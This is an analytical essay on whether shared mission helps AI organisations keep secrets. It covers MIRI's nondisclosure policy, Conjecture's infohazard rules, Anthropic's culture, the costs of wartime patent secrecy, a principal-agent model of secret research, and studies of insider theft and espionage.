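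Reputation can protect a secret even when the person holding it doesn't believe in the mission, as long as their peers do and would shun someone who talked. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the rulebook of a small AI safety company, relies mostly on this for trust between organisations: "if you leak agreed-upon secrets your reputation is forever tarnished". Conjecture thought the threat was strong enough at the time because the field was small. If so, it should weaken as the field grows, and it should deter traceable leaks far more than anonymous ones. Concern for reputation could even encourage a disclosure that peers admire. There would be reason to doubt that reputation deters leaks if known leakers still found jobs and collaborators as easily as before, or if close-knit groups leaked as much as loose ones.

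The last possibility is that committed people stay longer. Former employees who join a competitor can use what they know and have colleagues who want to hear it, and delaying a departure by a year can protect a technique that soon loses its value. If this explanation is right, commitment should reduce leaks through people who change employers but not affect how often current staff leak information. It would fail if committed people left as often as others, or if most leaks came from current staff. Commitment can also drive people out, as when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing about its direction and took what they knew to a new competitor.

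These mechanisms protect against some of the ways information can get out better than others. Accepting the reasons for secrecy should help most with careless talk, provided people also learn what counts as giving something away. None of the four does much once an intruder has stolen an employee's password.

### MIRI's policy of not disclosing by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on making advanced AI safe, announced that it would keep most of its research results private by default. It would release them only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update*. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI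 was the first prominent organisation in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings.

The policy applied particularly to a group of projects that MIRI had begun in 2017 to find a new basis for machine learning, one that would produce systems people could understand and steer from the start. Hubinger's research was one exception. He wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he had agreed with MIRI to keep his work public by default, because he thought progress on safety required collaboration across the field.

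Soares didn't name anyone who would decide on releases. In a footnote about MIRI's closed research retreats, he described an understanding that ideas would leave the room only with everyone's active support, and perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". A commenter replying to Hubinger's post gave a more relaxed reading, in which work should be made public without much procedure if all the researchers on the project thought it obviously should be. The commenter also warned that people used to publishing would be too quick to call their work obviously safe. On either reading, the researchers themselves had a large say in what was released.

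Part of the argument for the policy was that nobody could tell in advance which safety ideas were dangerous. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing an idea like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI hoped to understand how to build AI that people could control, and Soares thought this understanding might resemble either one. Since it could take years to find out which, he favoured long delays before release.

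Soares's more unusual argument was that secrecy helps researchers think. MIRI's staff knew that a safety idea might also help someone build more powerful AI. Checking ideas for that danger took effort, so they tended to avoid whole areas of thought they hadn't checked. Soares wrote that researchers needed "to not have walls within their own heads". Under the new policy, they could think of an idea and discuss it with colleagues, and ask whether it was dangerous only when someone wanted to tell outsiders. He claimed this helped even when the original fear proved silly, because researchers no longer had to settle the question before speaking.

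The evidence for this was reports from researchers, including Soares, who felt that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely in closed rooms and retreats. These reports are hard to interpret because retreats differ from ordinary work in other ways. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* observed that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually productive conversations, and attributed much of their energy to novelty and a fixed end date. Secrecy may have helped too, but nobody compared closed retreats with open ones.

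Some of the reasons for the policy had little to do with danger. Soares thought that MIRI's half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback. He called these drawbacks substantial and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy earlier.

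The policy therefore relied on a shared mission. MIRI presented secrecy as a relief from a worry its researchers already had, while most employers ask staff to accept it as a burden. People who see it as a relief have little reason to resent the rule. However, Soares's claim was about the quality of research, and he did not say that people who believe in the mission leak less.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would be useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. It has produced very little such data. Soares said in December 2020 that the closed research MIRI's leaders had cared about most had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and outsiders can't judge because they have never seen the work. Most of MIRI's other research was still undisclosed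 by default then, although MIRI published some of it.

MIRI gave the 2017 projects only limited support over the next two years, and then changed direction. Malo announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) described its new focus as warning policymakers and the public, which secrecy does little to help. MIRI doesn't seem to have formally ended the 2018 policy. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal view said MIRI had adopted its closed stance years earlier, and thought people overestimated how much it had withheld for fear of speeding up AI.

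The episode can't show whether shared belief prevents leaks. No major leak of the research is publicly known, but few people were trying to get it, and Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. A company whose training methods are worth billions faces people who are much more determined to learn them.

### Conjecture's rules for dangerous information

In July 2022, Conjecture published its internal policy on infohazards (true information whose spread could cause harm), partly so that others could hold the company to account. Conjecture applied the policy only to information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Staff could not use it to hide information merely because it would embarrass the company.

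Within that area, the policy covered code, techniques and theories that make training faster. It also covered the fact that Conjecture was using, or even considering, a public technique, because the company's interest might draw attention to it.

The policy sorted information into three categories:

| Category | Who may know | How staff tell someone new | Who can approve a wider category |
|---|---|---|---|
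| Secret | People on a written list, who may include outsiders | Ask the project leader, then give everyone on the list a chance to object | Everyone on the project and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another safety organisation | Check whether the group already knows, explain who else does, then tell colleagues | Everyone on the project, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
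| Public | Anyone | Use discretion | Not applicable |

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was its infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. If members of a secret project disagreed about admitting someone, he decided. He could veto a unanimous choice only if he knew something relevant that the others didn't. Three named colleagues were in line to succeed him, in a fixed order.

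Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start out secret. Members could agree in writing that certain facts about a secret project were safe to share more widely, and those facts then counted as private. Staff were supposed to discuss secret and private projects aloud where possible, because written messages leave copies. People who moved to other work stayed on record as knowing the secret.

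Conjecture grouped secrets by project because researchers who had to remember whether each idea was secret would eventually make a mistake. Projects are also easier to track than single ideas, since a company can put a whole code repository behind a permission list. The drawback is that harmless information inside a secret project becomes secret too.

At Conjecture, deliberate violations led to dismissal, even for senior leaders. The coordinator judged whether a disclosure was deliberate and had to explain the decision to everyone who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, the next person in line took over. Conjecture treated mistakes more gently, especially in the first months, because it wanted staff to report them quickly.

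The policy's stated aim was mainly to prevent accidental leaks, and most of its practical advice concerned them. Conjecture left defence against spies to later security rules. If someone at a social event mentioned an idea close to a secret project, staff could listen but not contribute, even if they might never get another chance to talk to that person. After a slip, staff were to consult the project leader before going back to the listeners, since asking people to forget something shows them that it matters. The policy discouraged telling romantic partners about secret projects, however trustworthy the partners were, because every colleague would then have to trust everyone else's partner.

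Conjecture also took the emotional strain of secrecy seriously. Many of its staff were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and talked a lot about work when they did. Someone who felt isolated or stressed was more likely to reveal a secret. The company therefore considered giving people at least some work they could discuss, and letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project. It preferred not to hire people who had trouble keeping secrets, though a person can be discreet without caring about the mission. It admitted that it couldn't select perfectly for discretion and that candidates couldn't predict their own behaviour.

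Conjecture had a clear purpose and a small staff, but it still concluded that "trust does not scale". It calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. With 99% it is 74%. By the same arithmetic, if only five people know a secret and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five do so is 77%. To reach that figure with 30 people through commitment instead of restricted access, the company would have to raise each person's reliability to about 99.1%, making everyone roughly six times less likely to leak. Conjecture combined the two approaches, using need-to-know to limit the number of people and shared concern to make them careful.

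### What Anthropic claims for its culture

Anthropic's published values include putting the mission first. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would rather have a small group of very able people who shared the company's purpose than a far larger group in which only some did. He said Anthropic had slowed its hiring after rapid growth earlier that year. He argued that people who trust each other and share a purpose are less likely to split into factions with their own goals.

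Amodei also works to maintain this commitment after people join. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he estimated he spent a third or more of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he talks to staff about the company, its models and the wider industry, and he often writes to them on Slack. He said he could speak to them without a filter because Anthropic tries to hire people it can trust.

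That remark comes closest to a claim about leaks, since a chief executive who speaks so freely is relying on his audience not to repeat what he says. But Amodei was explaining why he could be candid, and he didn't claim that committed staff leak less. When Patel asked him directly about leaks in 2023, he pointed to Anthropic's limits on access. He didn't credit Anthropic's culture with protecting its secrets in any of these interviews.

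### Whether this picture of secrecy is realistic

Critics argue that communities concerned with AI risk overestimate what secrecy can do. A small non-profit can't keep out a government that wants its research. Once more than a few people know something interesting, they can at most slow its spread, and the spread is uneven. An idea may go unnoticed for years, then circulate quickly through a large institution once someone there sees its importance. Meanwhile, the group's own allies hear of it late or through rumours, because nobody can list in advance everyone who would find it useful.

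Good intentions also don't guarantee that people understand the rules they have agreed to. Under the Chatham House Rule, people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. One commenter on *On the Chatham House Rule*, who often went to such events, found that many organisers didn't seem to grasp the rule's full consequences. If people who care about confidentiality struggle with such a short rule, a company can't expect commitment alone to prevent mistakes.

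Defenders can reply that these policies were meant to stop casual spread, not state espionage. Conjecture said so openly. MIRI's reasons for its policy mostly concerned what to publish and when, and they would hold even if a foreign intelligence service could read every file. Most people who might pick up an idea at a party or from a blog post aren't spies, and if a technique's spread is delayed by a year, it can be obsolete by the time others learn it.

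I find the reply convincing as a defence of modest aims, but it gives up some ground.

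## The case for openness and the measured costs of secrecy

If secrecy mostly slows the casual spread of ideas, an organisation has to weigh that delay against what it loses by keeping quiet. Supporters of openness think the loss is large. They argue that secretive groups miss their own errors, repeat each other's work and deter good researchers, and that outsiders can't check their safety claims. They add that competitors soon find most ideas anyway.

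### Arguments for keeping few secrets

In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which somebody important wants to protect for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. Critics inside a secret project can't call on outside experts, so the side with more influence tends to win. Kantrowitz thought a secret project could survive this if it was only making small improvements to known technology. Ambitious projects suffer more because they usually start in a wrong direction and have to change course.

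He also thought the damage from secrecy grew with time. A newly secretive organisation still has the habits it formed in the open, so secrecy can work well in an emergency such as a war. But over the years, waste and self-interest spread because nobody outside can question them.

Kantrowitz drew some of his evidence from a defender of secrecy, Admiral Bobby Inman, who had directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. Inman objected to open research on cryptography because he feared that a few mathematicians with no access to the agency's secrets would show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that, if so, a small open programme could find things that those countries' secret programmes had missed. The United States might be missing things for the same reason.

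The essay gives few examples, and there are good reasons to doubt that secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts. Private companies develop most of their products in secret, and many of them do well. The NSA and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline, although they might have done better in the open. Competition may protect companies, since a firm that hides its bad decisions still loses customers because of them.

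The argument that secrecy leads to repeated work is older than AI. In 2012 the US patent office asked whether the government should keep economically important inventions secret, and the Intellectual Property Owners Association objected that inventors would lose technical information they needed. In AI research, that information includes which approaches failed. If five companies each spend a month on an approach that doesn't work, and none reports it, four of those months are largely wasted.

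Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and left the company in late 2025, has long argued that a company can't attract the best scientists if it forbids them to publish. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and someone who spends five years on secret projects has little to show the next employer. MIRI expected its own secrecy to make recruiting harder. But OpenAI and Anthropic have hired many leading researchers while publishing less, so high pay and access to computing power seem to make up for much of this disadvantage in recruiting.

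The Foundation Model Transparency Index argues that the public can't hold AI developers to account without knowing how they build and test their models. A company that publishes only its own conclusions about safety is asking people to trust it. They might hesitate, given that Google DeepMind reportedly held back work in which Google's models did worse than others. This argument supports disclosing test methods and results, but it gives much less reason to publish methods for cheaper training.

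Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the release of Meta's models in a July 2024 essay. He expected AI development to remain so competitive that giving away any one model would not give away a large advantage. He also thought that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly deprive smaller companies, universities and start-ups of access to them. Rivals find some ideas for themselves sooner than others.

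Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. But in August 2026, according to the *Hindustan Times*, it launched Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download. A company can release weights and still keep its algorithmic insights secret, because people can run and modify a model without learning how it was trained. Meta had already released Llama 4 without a technical report.

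### What wartime secrecy orders did to invention

Most of these arguments lack measurements. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) is a rare attempt to measure the costs of secrecy, using patent records from the Second World War.

In July 1940 Congress gave the US patent office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. When it did so, the office suspended the patent application, and the inventor could neither disclose the invention nor appeal. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. Inventors could offer their inventions to the government, but it promised to consider paying them only if they eventually received a patent. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications filed, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them at once at the end of November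 1945.

Gross found 8,475 of the affected patent applications in government archives, about three quarters of the likely total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

Officials had picked out important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same kind and year. Simply comparing secret patents with the rest would have made secrecy look helpful, so he made two other comparisons.

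One concerned the firms and other patent holders that received the orders. For each holder that had patented before the war and received at least one order, Gross calculated the share of its wartime applications that the patent office had made secret. He asked whether holders with a high share were less likely to file any patents in the affected field after the war. The table compares a holder whose applications in a field were all secret with one whose applications were almost all open. The figures are his estimates of the difference in percentage points, measured against the same holders' patenting in 1930–34.

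| Patent holders | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| Without contracts from the wartime research agency | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| With such contracts | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fewer than 20 patents before the war | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |
| 20 or more patents before the war | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

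A patent holder with half its applications secret would show about half the effect. The damage was mainly to small patent holders and those without a government customer, and it lasted more than a decade after the secrecy orders ended. Some holders stopped patenting altogether. The effect was largest for those that had worked in only one field before the war, perhaps because they had no other field to turn to.

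These firms may have kept inventing but protected their work as trade secrets instead of patenting it. Gross thinks they probably did less research, because large firms should have responded more strongly if firms had only changed how they protected inventions. He can't rule out a switch to trade secrets, since his data cover patents and not research.

Gross also compared secret patents from each year with others of the same kind and age, checking whether later inventors built on them by looking for citations in their patents. Because the patent office lifted the secrecy orders together, an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret much longer than one from 1945. Secrecy delayed the average 1940 patent by about two and a half years and had no clear effect on the timing of 1945 patents.

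He found no clear effect across all patents. Among holders without contracts from the wartime research agency, secret patents from 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely to ever be cited than similar patents that officials had reviewed and left open, although this estimate is only weakly significant. For patents from 1945, the comparison was about 13 percentage points more favourable to the secret ones. About 86% of all patents in this group were eventually cited, so the difference between long and short secrecy was noticeable but not large.

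The gap appeared mainly in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up work, but that inventors didn't permanently forget the ideas. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners added most of them, and the printed record of them begins only in 1947. He got similar results when he traced new technical words from patent titles through later patents, though that sample was small.

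Contractors again showed no detectable loss. This may be partly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers and other trusted people. If so, some of the loss under secrecy came from withholding inventions from people who could have built on them safely. But the contractors also had government money and work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing.

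Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest US chemical manufacturer, for 572 new word stems from chemical patents. About 10% of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions secret. During the war, new terms from secret patents appeared in patents and books no more often than other new terms did, but they became markedly more common from 1945. This is evidence that secrecy can work, at least for a few years and when backed by the threat of prison. The orders' effect on American invention as a whole is unclear, because the most affected fields were growing quickly both before and after the war.

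AI companies differ from these inventors because they choose what to keep secret and can still sell products based on it. The wartime orders took away both patent rights and customers, so the fall in patenting is weak evidence of how secrecy would affect OpenAI's incentive to do research. The lost follow-up work is more relevant, because a company that withholds a training method stops outsiders from improving it, whether or not the company profits from the secret.

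### How a secret option can help radical ideas

The best counter-argument is that some valuable ideas would never get a first test in the open. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) develops this argument for government agencies. It tries to explain why secretive intelligence and defence agencies have produced radical inventions such as the reconnaissance satellite, even though researchers broadly agree that organisations innovate more when employees share ideas.

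Their explanation is a principal-agent model, which describes how someone with authority (the principal) deals with someone who acts on their behalf (the agent). Here the principal is a manager and the agent is a researcher with a risky idea. The model runs as follows:

1. The researcher can drop the idea, propose it openly or test it in secret.
2. If she proposes it openly, the manager decides whether to allow a pilot study. A pilot has a political cost, such as a scandal over a dangerous experiment or an accusation that he wasted public money.
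3. If she tests it in secret, she bears the full cost of the pilot herself. The manager bears only a fraction, because people partly excuse him for not knowing.
4. Either way, the pilot gives evidence about whether the idea works, and may improve it. The manager then decides whether to put it into use.
5. If he approves, he bears the full political cost of using it, and the researcher bears only a fraction.

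Let *k* be the cost of the pilot and *c* the cost of putting the idea into use, and suppose both people are equally sensitive to them. Let *x* be the fraction that falls on the person who didn't make the decision. The chance that a pilot will persuade the manager is *λ*, and *b* is the benefit that he and the researcher expect in that case. If the idea isn't promising enough to use untested, secrecy makes the difference when

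*λ*(*b* − *c*) < *k* < *λ*(*b* − *xc*)

When the first inequality holds, the manager refuses an open pilot. When the second holds, the researcher is willing to do it in secret.

In an invented example, suppose the benefit is 100, the cost of use is 40, the pilot costs 15, the chance of success is 20%, and the person who didn't decide bears a quarter of any cost. The manager expects an open pilot to bring him 12 (20% of 60), which is less than the 15 it costs, so he refuses. The researcher would bear only 10 of the cost of use, so she expects 18 (20% of 90) and goes ahead. This also leaves the manager better off than if nobody had tested the idea, because he expects 12 from the pilot and bears only 3.75 of its cost.

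In this example, both people want the same thing, and secrecy is useful because it lets them split a cost that neither would bear alone. In standard principal-agent models, by contrast, employees hide their actions because their goals differ from the manager's.

Joseph and Poznansky then gave the manager a free and perfect way to monitor the researcher. He may still choose not to use it, because if he finds a pilot that he would have refused, he has to stop it or accept full responsibility. Not looking lets him keep the chance of a success and most of his excuse. With the numbers above, researchers hide pilots that cost between 12 and 18, and the manager prefers not to know as long as he expects a hidden pilot to cost less than 48.

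In the model, secrecy is the better choice for two kinds of idea. Some are so new that nobody can tell whether they will help or do harm, so a pilot could change the manager's mind. Others look very promising but require research that would be embarrassing or immoral. Under the model, secret projects would fail more often than open ones, but their successes would include more radical inventions.

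The manager also has to believe the researcher's report, since the researcher could invent good results. Joseph and Poznansky found that honest secret research needs an "unscrupulous patriot", someone who doesn't mind controversial research but cares a great deal about whether the finished product would harm the country. Her strong commitment to the mission makes her honest about results, but it doesn't make her methods acceptable.

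Their main example of the danger is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, authorised the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run it with $300,000 outside normal financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, died after one of these experiments. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgement in a letter, but the CIA didn't widen its investigation to the whole programme. Gottlieb eventually concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to use. The case fits the model, but it involved years of abuse and produced nothing the agency wanted.

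The CORONA reconnaissance satellite is a more attractive example because it comes close to showing what happened to the same idea with and without a secret option. The Air Force had begun a satellite programme, but the research team couldn't build even a mock-up without approval from Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force. Quarles refused to fund serious development because he doubted the technology and was under pressure to save money. The team then planned to cancel the programme publicly and restart it in secret through the CIA. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which changed American officials' minds about space. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case, so it is hard to say how much of CORONA's success was due to secrecy.

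The argument holds only if managers fear blame for approving a pilot and their not knowing about it would partly excuse them. Researchers must also be able to run the pilot without the manager's help, and the manager must be able to trust what they report. These conditions are less common in AI companies than in government. Companies often reward risky research, as Joseph and Poznansky note of private firms generally. A researcher can try a small idea unnoticed, but a large training experiment needs computing power that somebody has to allocate.

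The argument also depends on researchers being able to hide work from their managers. A company that publishes nothing but watches every experiment would gain none of this benefit. Anthropic's planned "eyes on everything" logging would make hidden pilots much harder to run, which would help prevent dangerous ones but also hinder those that are merely eccentric. A company could get some of the same benefit openly by giving researchers a small budget and promising not to blame managers for what the researchers try.

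### Openness inside and openness to the world

An organisation can share information freely among its staff and publish nothing, as a company at RAND's lowest security level might. METR, by contrast, publishes many of its methods but keeps its work on unreleased models from most of its staff. University departments usually share information both internally and publicly, while classified programmes tend to restrict both kinds of sharing.

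The two kinds of openness have different benefits. Internal openness lets colleagues notice that an experiment contains a mistake or that another team has already run it. Publication brings in critics who don't depend on the organisation for their jobs, and it lets rivals use the result. Hubinger keeps his research public because he believes progress on AI safety needs collaboration across the field, which is a reason for openness with outsiders. Much of Kantrowitz's argument about errors could apply to a company that never publishes, if staff on other projects can see and criticise the work.

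Joseph and Poznansky argue that national security agencies often need internal secrecy to keep secrets from outsiders. AI companies compartmentalise information for the same reason. Stronger protection against outsiders therefore usually reduces internal criticism too, even though the organisation did not intend this.

A company can limit this loss by choosing what to hide. It could keep the exact settings of a training recipe within one team while telling everyone that the project exists, what it is for and how its results are measured. Colleagues could then question the evidence without learning how to copy the method. This wouldn't work if the project's existence is itself secret.

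### What some researchers say about secrecy at MIRI

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, described its internal secrecy in an October 2021 essay. By her account, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. She also wrote that people tried to persuade her that talking openly about AI, even in general terms, could endanger the world.

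This account is hard to reconcile with Soares's later claim that secrecy let MIRI's researchers talk to each other more freely, but both could be accurate. People inside a closed project may speak openly to the few others on it while learning very little about anything else. An executive who matches researchers with each other can also make only the connections he or she thinks of, whereas two researchers talking at lunch may discover one that nobody expected.

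The rule against asking has a reasonable defence. As METR warns its staff, refusing to answer a question can give a secret away. If nobody asks, colleagues avoid this risk and don't have to lie. Many companies also keep projects from staff who aren't working on them, and MIRI had a stronger reason than most to be careful because it feared speeding up dangerous technology. But a small research institute depends heavily on conversation between colleagues, so the rule may do more harm there than at a large manufacturer.

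Thomas Kwa joined a confidential research project at MIRI in 2022 and discussed it with former teammates in a dialogue published in October 2023. Much of the response concerned the project's management and communication, which could have caused trouble in an open project too. Someone who had a bad time on a secret project may blame the secrecy for other problems. Secrecy may also have made those problems worse, since people who can't describe their work to friends outside the project have fewer ways to find out whether their situation is normal.

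These accounts come from a few people at one small non-profit, and people with strong feelings about a workplace are more likely to write about it. They show that secrecy between colleagues can be a burden even for people who share the organisation's concerns, but not how common that burden is or whether MIRI would have done better research without the secrecy. The failure of its main closed projects doesn't settle the question about research quality, because open research on difficult problems often fails too.

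### Whether secrecy hides an institution's mistakes

The most serious charge against secrecy is that it stops an institution from noticing its own mistakes. Staff who might object don't see the evidence. Leaders can dismiss outside critics for lacking the secret information, and the people who have it often depend on those leaders for promotion. An organisation could misjudge its own research or its rivals' progress for years.

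Supporters of this view often cite the Cold War "missile gap". In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst during that period, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the head of the US bomber command thought in August 1961 that the Soviets had about 1,000. The following month, an intelligence assessment based on satellite photographs put the number at four.

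According to Ellsberg, restricted access to intelligence was part of the problem. Army and Navy intelligence had believed for some time that the Soviets had only a few missiles. RAND's analysts depended on the Air Force, whose estimates were much higher, and hadn't seen the dissenting view. When the photographs settled the matter, most of his colleagues lacked the clearance to see them. Some of the country's best-informed strategists had based years of work on a threat that barely existed, and they were slow to accept this.

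This is good evidence that an institution can keep information from the people who need it to correct a mistake, but weaker evidence that secrecy caused the mistake. The Soviet Union hid its missile programme and boasted about it, so the United States had little reliable information before it had reconnaissance satellites. The Air Force had an interest in high estimates because they supported its budget requests. Open debate might have exposed that interest sooner, but it couldn't have supplied the missing satellite photographs.

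Those photographs came from CORONA, a satellite whose planning had relied on internal secrecy. They helped to correct an error that internal secrecy had also prolonged. To correct it, officials had to share the photographs, and the Army's and Navy's doubts, with more of their own analysts. They could do this without publishing the photographs and so showing the Soviets how much the United States could see.

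## Who takes or leaks secrets, and why

The risk of sharing secrets with more staff depends on who discloses them and why. Most of the research covers people who stole from American companies or spied on the American government.

### Employees who take their work with them

Since 2002, the CERT Program, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of insiders who deliberately harmed their employers. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analyses 48 cases of insiders stealing confidential information, such as source code, product designs or business plans. All the thefts took place and were prosecuted in the United States. The team used court records and press reports, and excluded accidental disclosures.

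After long group discussions, the team settled on two patterns. By contrast, a single pattern fitted almost every case in CERT's study of sabotage of computer systems, according to a chapter of its guide to insider threats on InformIT, a publisher's website.

In 27 of the 48 cases the thief was an "entitled independent", the team's term for someone who acted mostly alone and wanted the information for a new job or a side business. In the team's account, an employee puts months of work into a product and comes to see it as their own. The employer then refuses them a raise, a promotion or a move, or threatens layoffs. They look for another job, and once they have an offer they copy the work to take with them. After his employer denied him a raise, one man stole its client database and, as he left, threatened to put the company out of business.

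In ten of the 27 cases, the person had no particular plan for what they took and kept it in case they ever needed it. Only six people tried to deceive their employer. Moore and colleagues attribute the low number to people believing they were doing nothing wrong.

The evidence that these thieves thought they owned what they took is thin. The team had interviews in some cases. Otherwise it relied on the finding that 60% of the thieves had either helped to develop what they took or signed an agreement about who owned it. Only 37% had helped to develop it. Signing such an agreement is weak evidence that an employee thought the work was theirs, because anyone who signs one has been told that the work belongs to the company.

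### Thefts that need a plan

The team called the other 21 cases "ambitious leader" cases, in which someone recruits insiders to take information for a larger purpose, usually to build a competing product or win over the employer's clients. In one case, a department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents for a competitor. Over a weekend he submitted resignation letters for himself and all of them, and they started work at the competitor the following week.

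Two or more insiders worked together in only about nine of the 48 thefts, so there was less conspiracy than the name suggests. In 12 of the 21 cases, the thief meant to help a foreign company or government, and the team counted this intention as a kind of recruitment. Average losses in those 12 cases were more than four times those from domestic thefts.

| Share of cases | Entitled independents (27) | Ambitious leaders (21) | All (48) |
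|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Ignored a signed agreement about ownership | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| Took information from their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Had helped to develop what they took | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
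| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Deceived the employer | 22% | 43% | 31% |

The table shows that ambitious leaders are more likely than entitled independents to take work that they helped to create, although Moore and colleagues suggest the opposite. A sense of ownership may therefore be common to both groups.

Fewer than a quarter of the thieves showed signs of dissatisfaction. Court records may leave out much private resentment, but an employer who watched only visibly unhappy staff would probably have missed most of these thefts.

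The timing of thefts is more useful to an employer. Over half of the thieves stole within a month of leaving, compared with 9% across all insider crimes in CERT's collection. About two thirds had already accepted another job or started a competing company when they stole. Some of this clustering could come from how employers find thefts, since a company has more reason to check the computer records of someone who has just joined a rival than those of someone who copied the same files and stayed.

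The cases also give some support to compartmentalisation. In 11 of the 21 ambitious-leader cases, the main insider had access to only part of what they wanted and had to get access to the rest. One woman asked her supervisor to put her on a special project that would let her see highly sensitive information. A few weeks later she left the country with a company laptop and many documents. An employee who has to ask for access or recruit a colleague gives the employer a chance to notice. But almost three quarters of all the thieves already had authorised access to what they took.

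Colleagues often discovered the thefts. Employees in non-technical jobs discovered 72% of those where the team could tell who had made the discovery. One thief demonstrated a slightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old co-workers recognised it and alerted the authorities.

### Why Americans have spied

People who steal secrets to take to a new job usually want to benefit themselves. The people in studies of espionage more often acted for a country or a cause.

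The US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare 209 people, grouped by when their espionage began. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest included people who fled or died before trial, and others against whom there was clear evidence. Some of the 209, such as the soldier Chelsea Manning, had given secrets to the public rather than to a foreign state.

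Herbig's team judged each person's motives from press reports, biographies and other published sources, and chose the strongest one.

| Strongest motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
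| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for 44% of people who began taking or leaking secrets before 1980, 63% of those who began in the 1980s, and 37% of those who began later. In the last group, divided loyalties were almost as common a motive, at just over a third.

Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn are a clear example. They spied for Cuba for three decades, without pay, because they believed in its revolution. But the category also covers people who felt attached to a country for other reasons, so the figures can't show how many people acted on principle, which is what an organisation with a mission would most like to know.

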